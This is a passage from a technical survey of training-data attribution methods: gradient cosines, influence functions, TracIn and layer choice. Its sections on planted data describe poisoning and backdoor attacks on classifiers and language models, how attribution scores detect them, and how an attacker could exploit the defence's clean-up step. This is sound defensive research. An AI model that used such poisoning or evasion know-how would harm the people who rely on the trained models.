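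This is a good reason not to delete atypical examples from a ranking altogether, since the model may depend mainly on one of them to get a similar test example right. It does not justify placing the same outlier at the top for hundreds of unrelated queries. A logistic regression has to fit an outlier with weights it uses for every input, which may be why the effects were so much broader in the retraining test by Barshan and colleagues.

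### Using long gradients to clean data

A score that ranks unusual examples first for any query is useful for finding wrong labels. This is why ranking by self-influence, which depends only on gradient norms, worked well in TracIn's original tests. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this further with a method for finding harmful training examples that uses no test examples or Hessian.

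The method starts from the influence function for the total loss on a dataset. That dataset's summed gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example, so only the training example's own gradient can determine whether it is harmful. The method assumes that harmful examples are a small minority in a converged model and that an outlier detector can pick them out from their gradients. It computes each training example's gradient, usually for the last layer only, flags a fixed share of the examples as outliers, deletes them and retrains the model. The experiments use three detectors. Two flag the largest gradients, measured by either the sum of absolute values (L1) or the ordinary norm (L2). The third is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that become separated from the rest after few splits.

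The argument has a gap, because an outlier need not be harmful. If the first two factors are fixed, harmful gradients are those on one side of a plane through the origin, but outliers can lie far out on either side. The rare but useful images that Feldman and Zhang identified could easily be outliers too.

A small test by Chhabra and colleagues illustrates the difference between finding errors and improving a model. They trained a network on 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, with 20 wrong labels. The two norm thresholds sorted 98% of the points correctly into clean and mislabelled, but test accuracy fell from 90% to 87% after they deleted the flagged points and retrained. The isolation forest sorted 96% correctly and raised test accuracy to 96%. Neither comparison is very informative, because calling every point clean would already be 92% correct and the test set had only 100 points.

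Their larger tests used CIFAR images with real labelling errors made by crowd workers. In each case they deleted 5% of the training set and averaged test accuracy over five runs:

| Training examples deleted | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Chosen by TracIn, last checkpoint | 91.47 | 89.98 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
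| Longest gradients, L1 | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Longest gradients, L2 | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

All the methods beat training on all the data, but no detector beat TracIn by as much as one point. One of the simple norm thresholds came first in every column, though not always the same one. On a subset of ImageNet with 40% of the labels flipped, both thresholds also beat the isolation forest by about one point. Gradient length alone seems to provide most of the benefit. It is also faster to use. On CIFAR-10, the L1 threshold took about half a second, compared with 23 seconds for a standard approximation to influence functions.

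Chhabra and colleagues also report perfect scores at matching prompts for the language model Llama-2-13B to training prompts of the same type. For that test they trained a separate isolation forest on each of the ten types, so their method used the type labels, while TracIn did not. The result shows that the types have distinct gradients, but it is not a fair comparison of attribution methods. A user must also choose how many examples to delete, and in clean data most of the outliers may be worth keeping.

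### Short responses in language models

In language models, a gradient's norm also depends on the length of the text. The loss on a response is usually the average over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. The response's gradient is therefore the average of the token gradients, which partly cancel because they point in different directions. If the token gradients were perpendicular and each had norm 1, their average would have norm 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.1 for 100. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *LearnAlign* that choosing training data by dot product can favour short responses.

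Short responses also tend to have a higher average loss per token. In a set of instructions and answers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*) found losses between 2 and 12 for responses of 4 to 9 tokens, but mostly between 1 and 4 for responses of 40 tokens or more. The first token is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways. The end marker of a short response is also hard to predict because the model has mostly seen longer responses. A long response also contains many easier tokens, which lower its average loss.

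Wang and colleagues studied which harmless-looking examples make a model less safe when it is fine-tuned on them. They scored each example by how far one training step on it would move the parameters towards those of a harmful model and away from those of a safe one. When they did not correct for the length of the step, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples had responses averaging just 12 tokens. They also grouped the examples by response length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group. The group with the shortest responses, averaging 3 tokens, did the least damage, and the resulting model complied with only 1.82% of harmful requests. In this case, the high scores of short responses seem to be inaccurate estimates of how much the examples reduce safety, as well as unhelpful explanations.

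Gradient methods do not always favour short texts. *Spokes* (2026) examines a method that selects pretraining documents for the variety of their gradients, and reports that the chosen documents averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample. This method does not select for large dot products with a query, so it need not share the bias of methods that do.

The direction of the bias also depends on how training combines token losses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts averaging within each response first, which weights all responses equally, with averaging over all tokens in a batch, which gives longer responses more weight. With batch-wide averaging, a response's contribution is proportional to the sum of its token gradients. If those gradients are perpendicular and have norm 1, the sum has norm 2 for 4 tokens and 10 for 100, so the longer response now has a gradient five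 times as large. A score that averages within each response therefore mismeasures a response's effect in a training run that averaged over the whole batch.

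## Does comparing only the direction of gradients fix the rankings?

When long gradients put the same outliers at the top of every ranking, dividing by the gradients' length brings up training examples that look more relevant and makes planted data much easier to find. But it also discards information about how much each example changes the model.

### Three ways to divide

Let g be the gradient of a training example and g′ that of the test example. The gradient dot product compares training examples at the same learning rate, so an example with a longer gradient gets a longer step. Suppose instead that every step moves the parameters the same small distance r. The step on the training example is then −r g/‖g‖, and the test loss changes by about

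−r (g′ · g)/‖g‖ = −r ‖g′‖ cos(g′, g)

For a given test example ‖g′‖ is the same in every score, so this ranks training examples exactly as the gradient cosine does.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, arrive at the cosine differently, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* repeats their argument. They start with the step that lowers the training example's own loss by a small fixed amount ε, which is −ε g/‖g‖². This step changes the test loss by −ε (g′ · g)/‖g‖². Dividing by the squared length favours training examples with short gradients, because they need a longer step to lower their own loss by ε. Charpiat and colleagues propose the cosine as a symmetric alternative that penalises long gradients less.

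Relative influence (RelatIF), from Barshan and colleagues, modifies the influence function. Removing a training example moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g/n, and one version of the score divides the influence by the length of that movement:

g′ᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖

Another version divides by √(gᵀH⁻¹g), which reflects how much removing the training example changes the loss across the data rather than how far it moves the parameters. Both versions need H⁻¹g for every training example, whereas an ordinary influence function needs only H⁻¹g′ for each test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one such product can take hours.

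The gradient cosine is a limiting case of the parameter version. Users often add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. If λ is much larger than the Hessian's own eigenvalues, the inverse is close to the identity divided by λ. λ then cancels, leaving (g′ · g)/‖g‖.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalised influence, replaces every gradient in a score with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

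GAS(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ))

When TracInCP sums over several checkpoints, it gives more weight to those where the test gradient is long, usually early ones. GAS weights checkpoints only by the learning rate. A layerwise version, GAS-L, scales each layer's part of the gradient to length 1 so that a few layers can't dominate the cosine. In one image classifier, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient norm.

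The choice of divisor can reverse a ranking. The toy model used earlier to introduce the Hessian has training gradients (−2, −4) for A and (−5, 0) for B, a test gradient of (−4, −2), and a Hessian with 10 and 1 on the diagonal. With signs chosen so that proponents score positive:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 16 | 20 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Dot product over squared training norm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
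| Influence function | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Relative influence, parameter version | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Relative influence, loss version | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Removing A moves the parameters eight times as far as removing B does, so dividing each score by that distance ranks B first. But most of the movement from removing A is in the second parameter, along which the loss is flat. Removing A therefore affects the loss only 2.6 times as much as removing B does, and dividing each score by the effect on the loss still ranks A first.

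### Do the top examples look relevant?

Hanawa and colleagues made the most thorough early comparison, running 14 similarity scores through their three tests. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, questions sorted by type, news items sorted by topic, and two small tables of measurements. They trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each dataset. The largest network had 2.2 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They repeated each test ten times, each time training on a subset of the data and sampling 500 test examples.

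A score passes the randomisation test if its rankings depend on what the network learned. The other two columns give the share of test examples whose top-ranked training example matched, averaged over datasets and models.

| Score | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Relative influence, loss version | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
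| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden activations | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The Fisher kernel is an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients. The cosine similarity of all hidden activations nearly matched that of gradients on subclasses, but on handwritten digits, the activation-based rankings from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.78.

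Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine. They trace the failures of the dot product, influence functions and the Fisher kernel to a few training examples with very long gradients. Dividing out the lengths in the Fisher kernel raised its score on the identical-class test from 0.20 to 0.93 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

The same division barely helped influence functions on that network, where they scored 0.10, which is chance level for ten classes, and the divided version, relative influence, scored 0.12. For a network that classifies questions, the division raised the score from 0.29 to 0.99. The average of 0.779 for relative influence therefore mixes near-perfect results with near-chance ones. Because the division helped so little on CIFAR-10, gradient length can't be the whole problem there. A poor estimate of the inverse Hessian could be another part of it,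 though the study doesn't test this.

The results behind the subclass average also vary widely. The gradient cosine scored 0.97 on handwritten digits with a convolutional network but only 0.43 on CIFAR-10, where the cosine of raw pixels scored 0.31. When ten classes are merged into two groups of five, a random example from the correct group shares the test example's subclass about 20% of the time. A stricter test required all ten top-ranked examples to share the test example's subclass. The gradient cosine met this requirement for 86% of the digits and 1% of the CIFAR-10 images.

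### How much of this is the label?

Hanawa and colleagues explain the cosine's success with a short calculation for logistic regression. The gradient there is the residual r, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the label, multiplied by the input x. The cosine therefore splits into two factors:

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

A residual's entry for the example's label is negative or zero, and its other entries are positive or zero. The cosine between two residuals is therefore never negative when the examples share a label, but it is often negative when their labels differ.

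For instance, suppose the model gives a test example probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and we label it with the first class, which the model predicts. Its residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training example of the first class with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has residual (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the residual cosine is 0.96. A training example of the second class with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the residual cosine is −0.72. If the first training input has a cosine of only 0.1 with the test input, that example still scores about 0.10, while the second-class example scores −0.72 even if its input points in the same direction as the test input.

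This makes the identical class test easy for the gradient cosine. The test example's gradient uses the label the model predicts, and the test checks whether the top-ranked example has that label. A method that picked a random training example of the predicted class would score 1.0. The dot product contains the same residual factor and also scored 1.00 for logistic regressions on CIFAR-10, questions and news. It did worse in the neural networks, where long gradients often outweighed the effect of the label.

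The subclass test is more informative because training never uses the original labels. On that test, the residual cosine alone did no better than chance, so the gradient cosine's advantage must come from the rest of the gradient.

Neither class test removes any training data. Hanawa and colleagues justify the tests by arguing that people stop trusting a model whose explanations look illogical, such as a frog given as the reason for classifying a cat as an animal. But a network may have learned something from frogs that helps it classify cats as animals. A score that correctly ranked a frog first would then fail the test.

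*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) chose the gradient cosine partly because of these results. It compares each method's ten highest-ranked training images for one test image. The gradient cosine retrieved visually similar images, while influence functions often retrieved images that looked like outliers. The comparison covers only one test image and gives no counts, so it doesn't measure how often the methods differ this way.

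The same study put a red square on the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For such a mistake, the gradient cosine ranked sheep with the square highest. This is the desired result, but the label may explain it, because a score that simply favoured images labelled "sheep" would also have retrieved images with the square.

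### Finding planted data

Data poisoning gives a better test because the planted examples are known to change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd first returned to their experiment with handwritten zeros mixed in with photographs of frogs and airplanes. None of the original methods had reliably found the zeros. After renormalisation, every method consistently ranked zeros as the top five training examples for a new zero, and GAS was the most accurate.

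They then tried four published attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. In the first image attack, a changed pixel or a faint noise pattern has a similar effect. The other two each target a single unaltered test example. One plants 50 specially worded film reviews to change the predicted sentiment of a chosen review, and the other plants 50 subtly altered images that keep their correct labels.

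The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the variants of each attack. The area is 1 when every planted example ranks above every clean one, and close to the fraction of examples that are planted when the order is random. The last column gives the same measure for finding the attacked test examples.

| Attack | Planted share | GAS | TracInCP | Influence functions | GAS, finding the target |
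|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits with noise | 1% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Images with a trigger | 1.5% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 0.07% | 1.00 | 0.20 | below 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Altered images | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement on film reviews comes from dividing out the gradients' lengths. For four of the eight targeted reviews, Hammoudeh and Lowd also report the gradient cosine at the final checkpoint alone. This cosine averaged 0.95, while TracInCP, which used several checkpoints, averaged 0.08. On the altered images, using several checkpoints mattered more. For three pairs of classes, TracInCP averaged 0.54, the final-checkpoint cosine 0.71 and GAS 0.91.

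A defender usually doesn't know which test example an attacker has targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for the target by calculating the GAS scores of all the training examples for each suspect test example. For an ordinary test example, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a target, the planted examples form a separate group far above the rest. The method measures each score's distance from the median, relative to the spread of the scores. It then ranks the test examples by this distance for their κ-th highest score, where κ is a small number such as 10. For six of the eight film reviews, the true target came first in every trial.

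Once a target was identified, the procedure removed its highest-scoring training examples and retrained the model, repeating this until the prediction changed. For the film reviews, this removed 99.6% of the planted examples and 0.02% of the clean ones, with no loss of test accuracy. The attack's success rate on the target fell from 97.9% to 0, but this was guaranteed because the procedure stops only when the attack has failed. On the altered images, it removed only 65% of the planted examples.

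An attacker who knows about GAS can optimise the altered images to have low GAS scores as well as to fool the model. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this, GAS's accuracy at finding the images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The clean-up is easier to exploit, because an attacker can add the trigger to a test image that the model already classifies correctly. If the defender mistakes this image for a target, the clean-up keeps deleting data until the model misclassifies it. In their tests, this cut accuracy on clean images by up to 21%.

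These results are stronger evidence than the class tests because the planted examples caused the predictions. They still favour similarity measures, since planted examples often share a trigger with their target or have internal representations designed to surround the target's. Influential training data doesn't have to resemble the test example so closely.

### Removing the top examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared rankings on ordinary data by retraining. They pre-trained a ResNet-9 on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. They chose test images that the fine-tuned models misclassified 10 to 20% of the time, removed a share of the highest-ranked training images, and fine-tuned 20 new models on the rest. Removing the images picked by a better ranking should cause more mistakes on the test image. They ran 30 trials for each of five pairs of classes.

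For influence functions, TracIn and TracInCP, removing data by the renormalised ranking caused at least as many mistakes on average as removing it by the original ranking, whatever share of the data was removed. As more data was removed, GAS kept about the same advantage over TracInCP, while the advantage of renormalised influence functions over the originals shrank. This supports using normalisation to find influential *groups*.

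It is consistent with the finding by Barshan and colleagues that removing the single example chosen by ordinary influence functions raised the test loss at least as much as removing the one chosen by relative influence. An outlier may have a large effect by itself, while similar, well-fitted examples can substitute for one another until most of them are removed.

A more recent check, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, involved adding data. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, the study selected the 20 images with the highest gradient cosine from a pool that the network had not trained on. One training step on one of these images lowered the test loss by 0.22 on average, but the study did not compare them with images chosen by dot product.

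### What the division costs

Cosines no longer add up to the change in loss. In the earlier two-step TracIn example, the scores of 0.1 for A and −0.0135 for B added up to roughly the true drop in test loss. With both gradients scaled to length 1, A scores 0.089 and B scores −0.095. Their sum is −0.005, which would mean that the run slightly raised the test loss.

The relative sizes of the scores are wrong too. B now has the larger score, although its step changed the test loss by about a seventh as much as A's. B's gradient was short because the model already fitted B fairly well, so training on it changed little. The cosine is undefined when a gradient is zero. When a gradient is nearly zero, rounding errors or sampling noise can determine its direction, and normalisation gives that direction as much weight as any other.

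Normalisation also makes self-influence useless for finding wrong labels, a task where it worked well for TracIn. The cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score. Barshan and colleagues say that influence functions and relative influence can't be compared in absolute terms, because what people want from an explanation depends on the case. They suggest that someone whose data may contain spurious examples could want to see the lists from both methods.

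## Which layers or internal representations should be compared?

Any gradient score, whether a dot product or a cosine, also depends on which parameters the gradients cover. Using all of them takes a lot of memory. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full gradient for a single fact takes up 32 gigabytes for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A hidden state, the activation vector for one token at one layer, takes up 16 kilobytes. Most users therefore compare only some layers.

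The last layer became the usual choice because its gradients take little compute. Each one is the residual times the activations, so comparing two of them requires no backward pass through the rest of the network. Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that for language classifiers the first layer works much better than the last. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both their reasoning and their recommendation.

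### Gradients that cancel

The argument for the first layer starts from parameters that many training examples push in opposite directions. Each example has a large gradient there, but the pushes cancel and the parameter hardly moves. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio for a set of weights W:

C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c ‖∇_W ℓ(zᵢ; θ_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖

The numerator adds up the lengths of all training examples' gradients at each checkpoint c, multiplied by the learning rate. The denominator adds up how far the weights moved between checkpoints.

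Suppose a model gives each word its own weight, adds a bias shared by all texts, and starts with every parameter at zero. Its loss is half the squared error. One training text is the word "superb" with target 1, and the other is "dreadful" with target −1. The gradient for "superb" is −1 on both its word weight and the bias, and the gradient for "dreadful" is 1 on both. A step on both texts moves the two word weights but leaves the bias at zero, so the bias has an infinite cancellation ratio. The ratio for the word weights is 1.4.

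The test text "delightful", with target 1, shares no words with the training texts, so only the bias contributes to its scores. "Superb" scores 1 and "dreadful" scores −1, even though training never changes the bias or teaches the model anything about "delightful". In a real dataset, thousands of training examples would get scores like these, which could make the few that matter hard to find.

Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. Apart from its word embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, including 102 biases. The summed gradient norms were 627,206 for the biases and 559,142 for all the other weights. Yet the biases moved a total distance of 0.74, compared with 4.37 for the weights, so their cancellation ratio was between six and seven times as high.

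Leaving these 102 parameters out of TracIn improved its results when the researchers deleted training examples and retrained. Deleting proponents lowered the prediction for the correct class by an average of 0.036 when the scores included the biases and 0.065 when they did not. Deleting opponents raised it by 0.011 with the biases and 0.046 without them.

They then left out the biases and compared layers:

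| Weights used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting proponents | Change after deleting opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers had less cancellation and gave better scores. Their gradients also differed more between examples. The average cosine between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to "shared logic" in the later layers. But the comparison covers only four layers of one small network, so cancellation could easily be a side effect of whatever makes the later layers less useful. The first layer also did only slightly better than all the layers together, so its main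 advantage is that it needs less computation.

### TracIn on word embeddings

The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. (Strictly, the rows belong to tokens, which can be parts of words.) In BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, this table holds 23 million of them. But a text's loss depends only on the rows for the words it contains, so its gradient is zero in every other row. In the dot product of two texts' gradients, only the rows for words that appear in both can contribute. At one checkpoint, this gives

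TracIn-WE(z, z′) = Σ ∇_w ℓ(z; θ) · ∇_w ℓ(z′; θ), summed over words w in both texts

where ∇_w is the gradient for the row of word w. As with TracInCP, one multiplies by the learning rate and adds up the checkpoints. A cheaper version keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text.

This score depends on context as well as shared words, because each row's gradient comes back through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The word "not" contributes 0.34 to the score between two examples that use it in similar negations ("I do not like him" and "I do not like to read"). It contributes −0.12 when the second example has the opposite label, and only −0.05 when "not" is part of "not only".

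The sum also shows which words link two texts. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, tells someone "too lazy to fix tags" to "end it". It is an opponent of two toxic test comments. The word "lazy" contributes −7.6 of its total score of −9.2 with the first, and "end" contributes −3.12 of −3.45 with the second.

For the main test, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on three datasets and a related model, RoBERTa, on one of them. In the toxic comments dataset, for example, they chose 40 test comments. For each test comment, they deleted the 10 to 100 highest- or lowest-scoring of the 50,000 training comments and retrained the model ten times per deletion. The table shows the average change in the prediction for the correct class.

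| Data and model | Proponents deleted: last layer | Proponents deleted: embeddings | Opponents deleted: last layer | Opponents deleted: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 | −0.100 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.021 | −0.166 | 0.028 | 0.130 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT (ten-word version) | 0.006 | −0.198 | 0.026 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

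For the BERT models, the differences are large compared with the variation between retrainings. On the sentence pairs, deleting 60 examples chosen using the embeddings had more effect than deleting 5,000 chosen using the last layer. For RoBERTa, the effects are only about twice their standard deviation. Influence functions and representer values, both computed from the last layer, did about as badly as last-layer TracIn.

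The scores can also help correct individual mistakes. The researchers took 40 misclassified comments, deleted 50 opponents of each and retrained. The new model classified the comment correctly 73% of the time when they used the embeddings to choose the opponents, and 33% of the time when they used last-layer influence functions. Retraining without deleting anything fixed 30% of the mistakes, so the last-layer method improved on that by only 3 percentage points.

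### Texts with few words in common

A method that sums over the words two texts share might miss texts that make the same point in different words. Yeh and colleagues reply that the start and end markers language models usually add to every text can help capture this similarity. The gradients for these markers also pass through the later layers, so they can reflect the meaning of the whole text.

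To test this, they ranked only the 5,000 toxic-comment training examples with the least word overlap with the test comment. Deleting the proponents chosen with the embeddings lowered the prediction by 0.018, compared with 0.006 for the last layer. When they excluded the markers and other common tokens, the effect disappeared.

However, this result held only when the word embeddings were frozen during training. With ordinary training, deleting the examples chosen by any of the methods made almost no difference, and the small changes went in the wrong direction. The paper's explanation is that trainable embeddings let words with similar meanings drift apart, so training on one affects the other less. The frozen-embedding test therefore shows that the markers can connect texts, but not that these connections matter much in a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

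Another result casts doubt on cancellation as the main problem with the last layer. For the toxic comments, on average, the 100 training examples with the highest last-layer TracIn scores included 49 of the 100 with the largest loss terms, but only 22 of the 100 with the most similar activations. One training comment was among the top 20 proponents or opponents of 39 of the 40 test comments. This is the familiar problem of a few examples with large gradients dominating the rankings.

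Yeh and colleagues also kept the loss terms but replaced the similarity of last-layer activations with TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. On toxic comments, deleting the proponents then lowered the prediction by 0.067, five times as much as with the last layer. Last-layer activations may discard too much about the text to distinguish similar examples. TF-IDF worked no better than the last layer on the sentence pairs, where a single "not" can reverse the answer.

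### Filtering out wrong labels

Vitel and Chhabra used the scores for a different task, finding bad training data. They took eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the training labels. On each task they fine-tuned four models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They added these matrices to the attention layers and also trained a classification head at the end of the model. They scored the training examples against 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy on separate test data. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

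The word embeddings again had the least cancellation, but cancellation poorly predicted which layers gave useful scores. The rank correlation between cancellation and accuracy after filtering was between −0.4 and 0.3, depending on the model and method, and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a parameter with high cancellation can make it easier to separate a mislabelled example from a clean one. In the toy model, if "dreadful" were mislabelled as positive, the bias would be the parameter that exposed it, because a positive test text gives it a score of −1. Opposite gradients cancel in the training update, but they also distinguish the examples. The theorem only proves that this happens for some validation example, and the researchers acknowledge that the reverse can happen too.

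The next table compares layers for the gradient dot product at one checkpoint, which Vitel and Chhabra call TracIn. They divided the attention layers into four equal groups. Each figure is a win rate, which is how often filtering with that group of layers gave better accuracy than filtering with another group on the same task and random seed.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
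|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention, second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Attention, third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention, last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In the three larger models, the best results came from the first half of the attention layers. The gradient cosine and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, mostly followed the same pattern, but in RoBERTa-Large both worked best in the second half. Despite the paper's title, the first layer beat the last in all four models. These results contradict the claim that the embeddings work best, but they support the warning against using the last layer.

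Llama was also an exception in that no method or layer in the main results gave better accuracy than removing 30% of the data at random, even when the filtering removed many wrong labels. The researchers later found that the gradient cosine beat random removal if they used one particular LoRA matrix in the eighth or ninth layer and combined the scores by voting. But they chose those layers because they were best at catching the flipped labels, which a user could not determine without already knowing which labels were wrong.

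### Voting instead of averaging

When a score covers several layers and many validation examples, the usual way to combine the results is to average them. A few very large scores can then outweigh all the others, and positive and negative scores can offset each other.

Vitel and Chhabra propose voting instead. In each layer, each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The filter removes the training examples with the most votes. A simpler alternative adds up each training example's ranks. Both ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

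For Mistral, with the gradient dot product over all layers, the choice made a large difference to accuracy (in percent):

| How the data was filtered | Question answering | Film-review sentiment | Sentence entailment | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 76.9 | 80.8 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| Average score | 72.1 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Sum of ranks | 79.1 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
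| Voting | 84.4 | 90.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 |

Averaging was worse than random removal on six of the eight tasks. The gain from voting can't come mainly from ignoring misclassified validation examples, because summing ranks also ignores them and helped much less. Voting usually made gradient cosine perform worse on Mistral, perhaps because dividing by gradient length had already removed the very large scores.

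Voting also nearly eliminated the differences between layers. In a comparison of all the filtering methods on Mistral, the gradient dot product with voting had a win rate between 0.73 and 0.83 for every group of layers. Switching from averaging to voting raised the classification head's win rate from 0.27 to 0.75 and the embeddings' from 0.50 to 0.76. Much of the head's weakness as a filter therefore seems to come from averaging its scores rather than from a lack of information in its gradients.

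### Why the two studies disagree

The best layer for finding the training examples that most affect one test prediction may not be the best for finding those that harm the model in general. Yeh and colleagues study the first task and delete at most 100 of 50,000 training examples on the smaller datasets. Vitel and Chhabra study the second, combining scores from 500 validation examples and deleting 30% of the training set. A shared word such as "lazy" may reveal which training comments affect one test comment. Across hundreds of validation examples, such links probably average out, so that the combined scores mainly reflect whether a training label is wrong.

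The studies also differed in whether they trained the word embeddings. In the main experiments by Yeh and colleagues, training changed the embeddings, so examples could influence one another through them. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings and calculated what their gradients would have been. A poor result for embeddings is less surprising when training never used those gradients.

Vitel and Chhabra also gave Qwen and Mistral a third task, finding training examples of the same type of grammar or arithmetic exercise as a test example. The best layer changed again. The early layers did worst, and layers around 20 to 24 generally did best, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. These are considerably later than the best layers for filtering wrong labels. For all these tasks, they recommend using one of the two LoRA matrices attached to the attention layers' value projections, which determine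 the information that one token passes to another.

### Comparing hidden states

Another option is to compare hidden states instead of gradients, which requires only a forward pass for each text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this representation similarity, or RepSim, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and report that it beat several influence methods by a wide margin.

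The experiments used Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on datasets whose examples fell into known categories. One dataset contained 20 harmful requests with harmful answers and about 230 harmless ones. In another, different trigger phrases produced different planted behaviours. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama-2 belonged to the same category as the test example.

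| Category to match | Gradient dot product | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (8% of the data) | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion expressed (5 categories) | 26.7% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformation (10 categories) | 14.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem (10 categories) | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Trigger phrase (5 triggers) | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

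LiSSA, an older approximation to the inverse Hessian, did about as badly as the plain dot product. Hidden states did less well further down the ranking. For Mistral, their top-ranked example for a harmful request was harmful 96% of the time, but their top 20 included only 16% of the harmful training examples, compared with 11% for the gradient dot product.

The comparison favours hidden states in two ways. Li and colleagues did not include the gradient cosine, which matches classes much better than the dot product does. They also used the standard implementations, which average the scores over all layers, as Vitel and Chhabra point out.

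More fundamentally, category membership is an imperfect proxy for influence. Li and colleagues expect the most influential examples to come from the test example's own category, which is plausible for a planted trigger but less certain for emotions or arithmetic. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of assumption by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The examples that three gradient-based methods ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. A test that counts only matching examples would treat those without it as errors.

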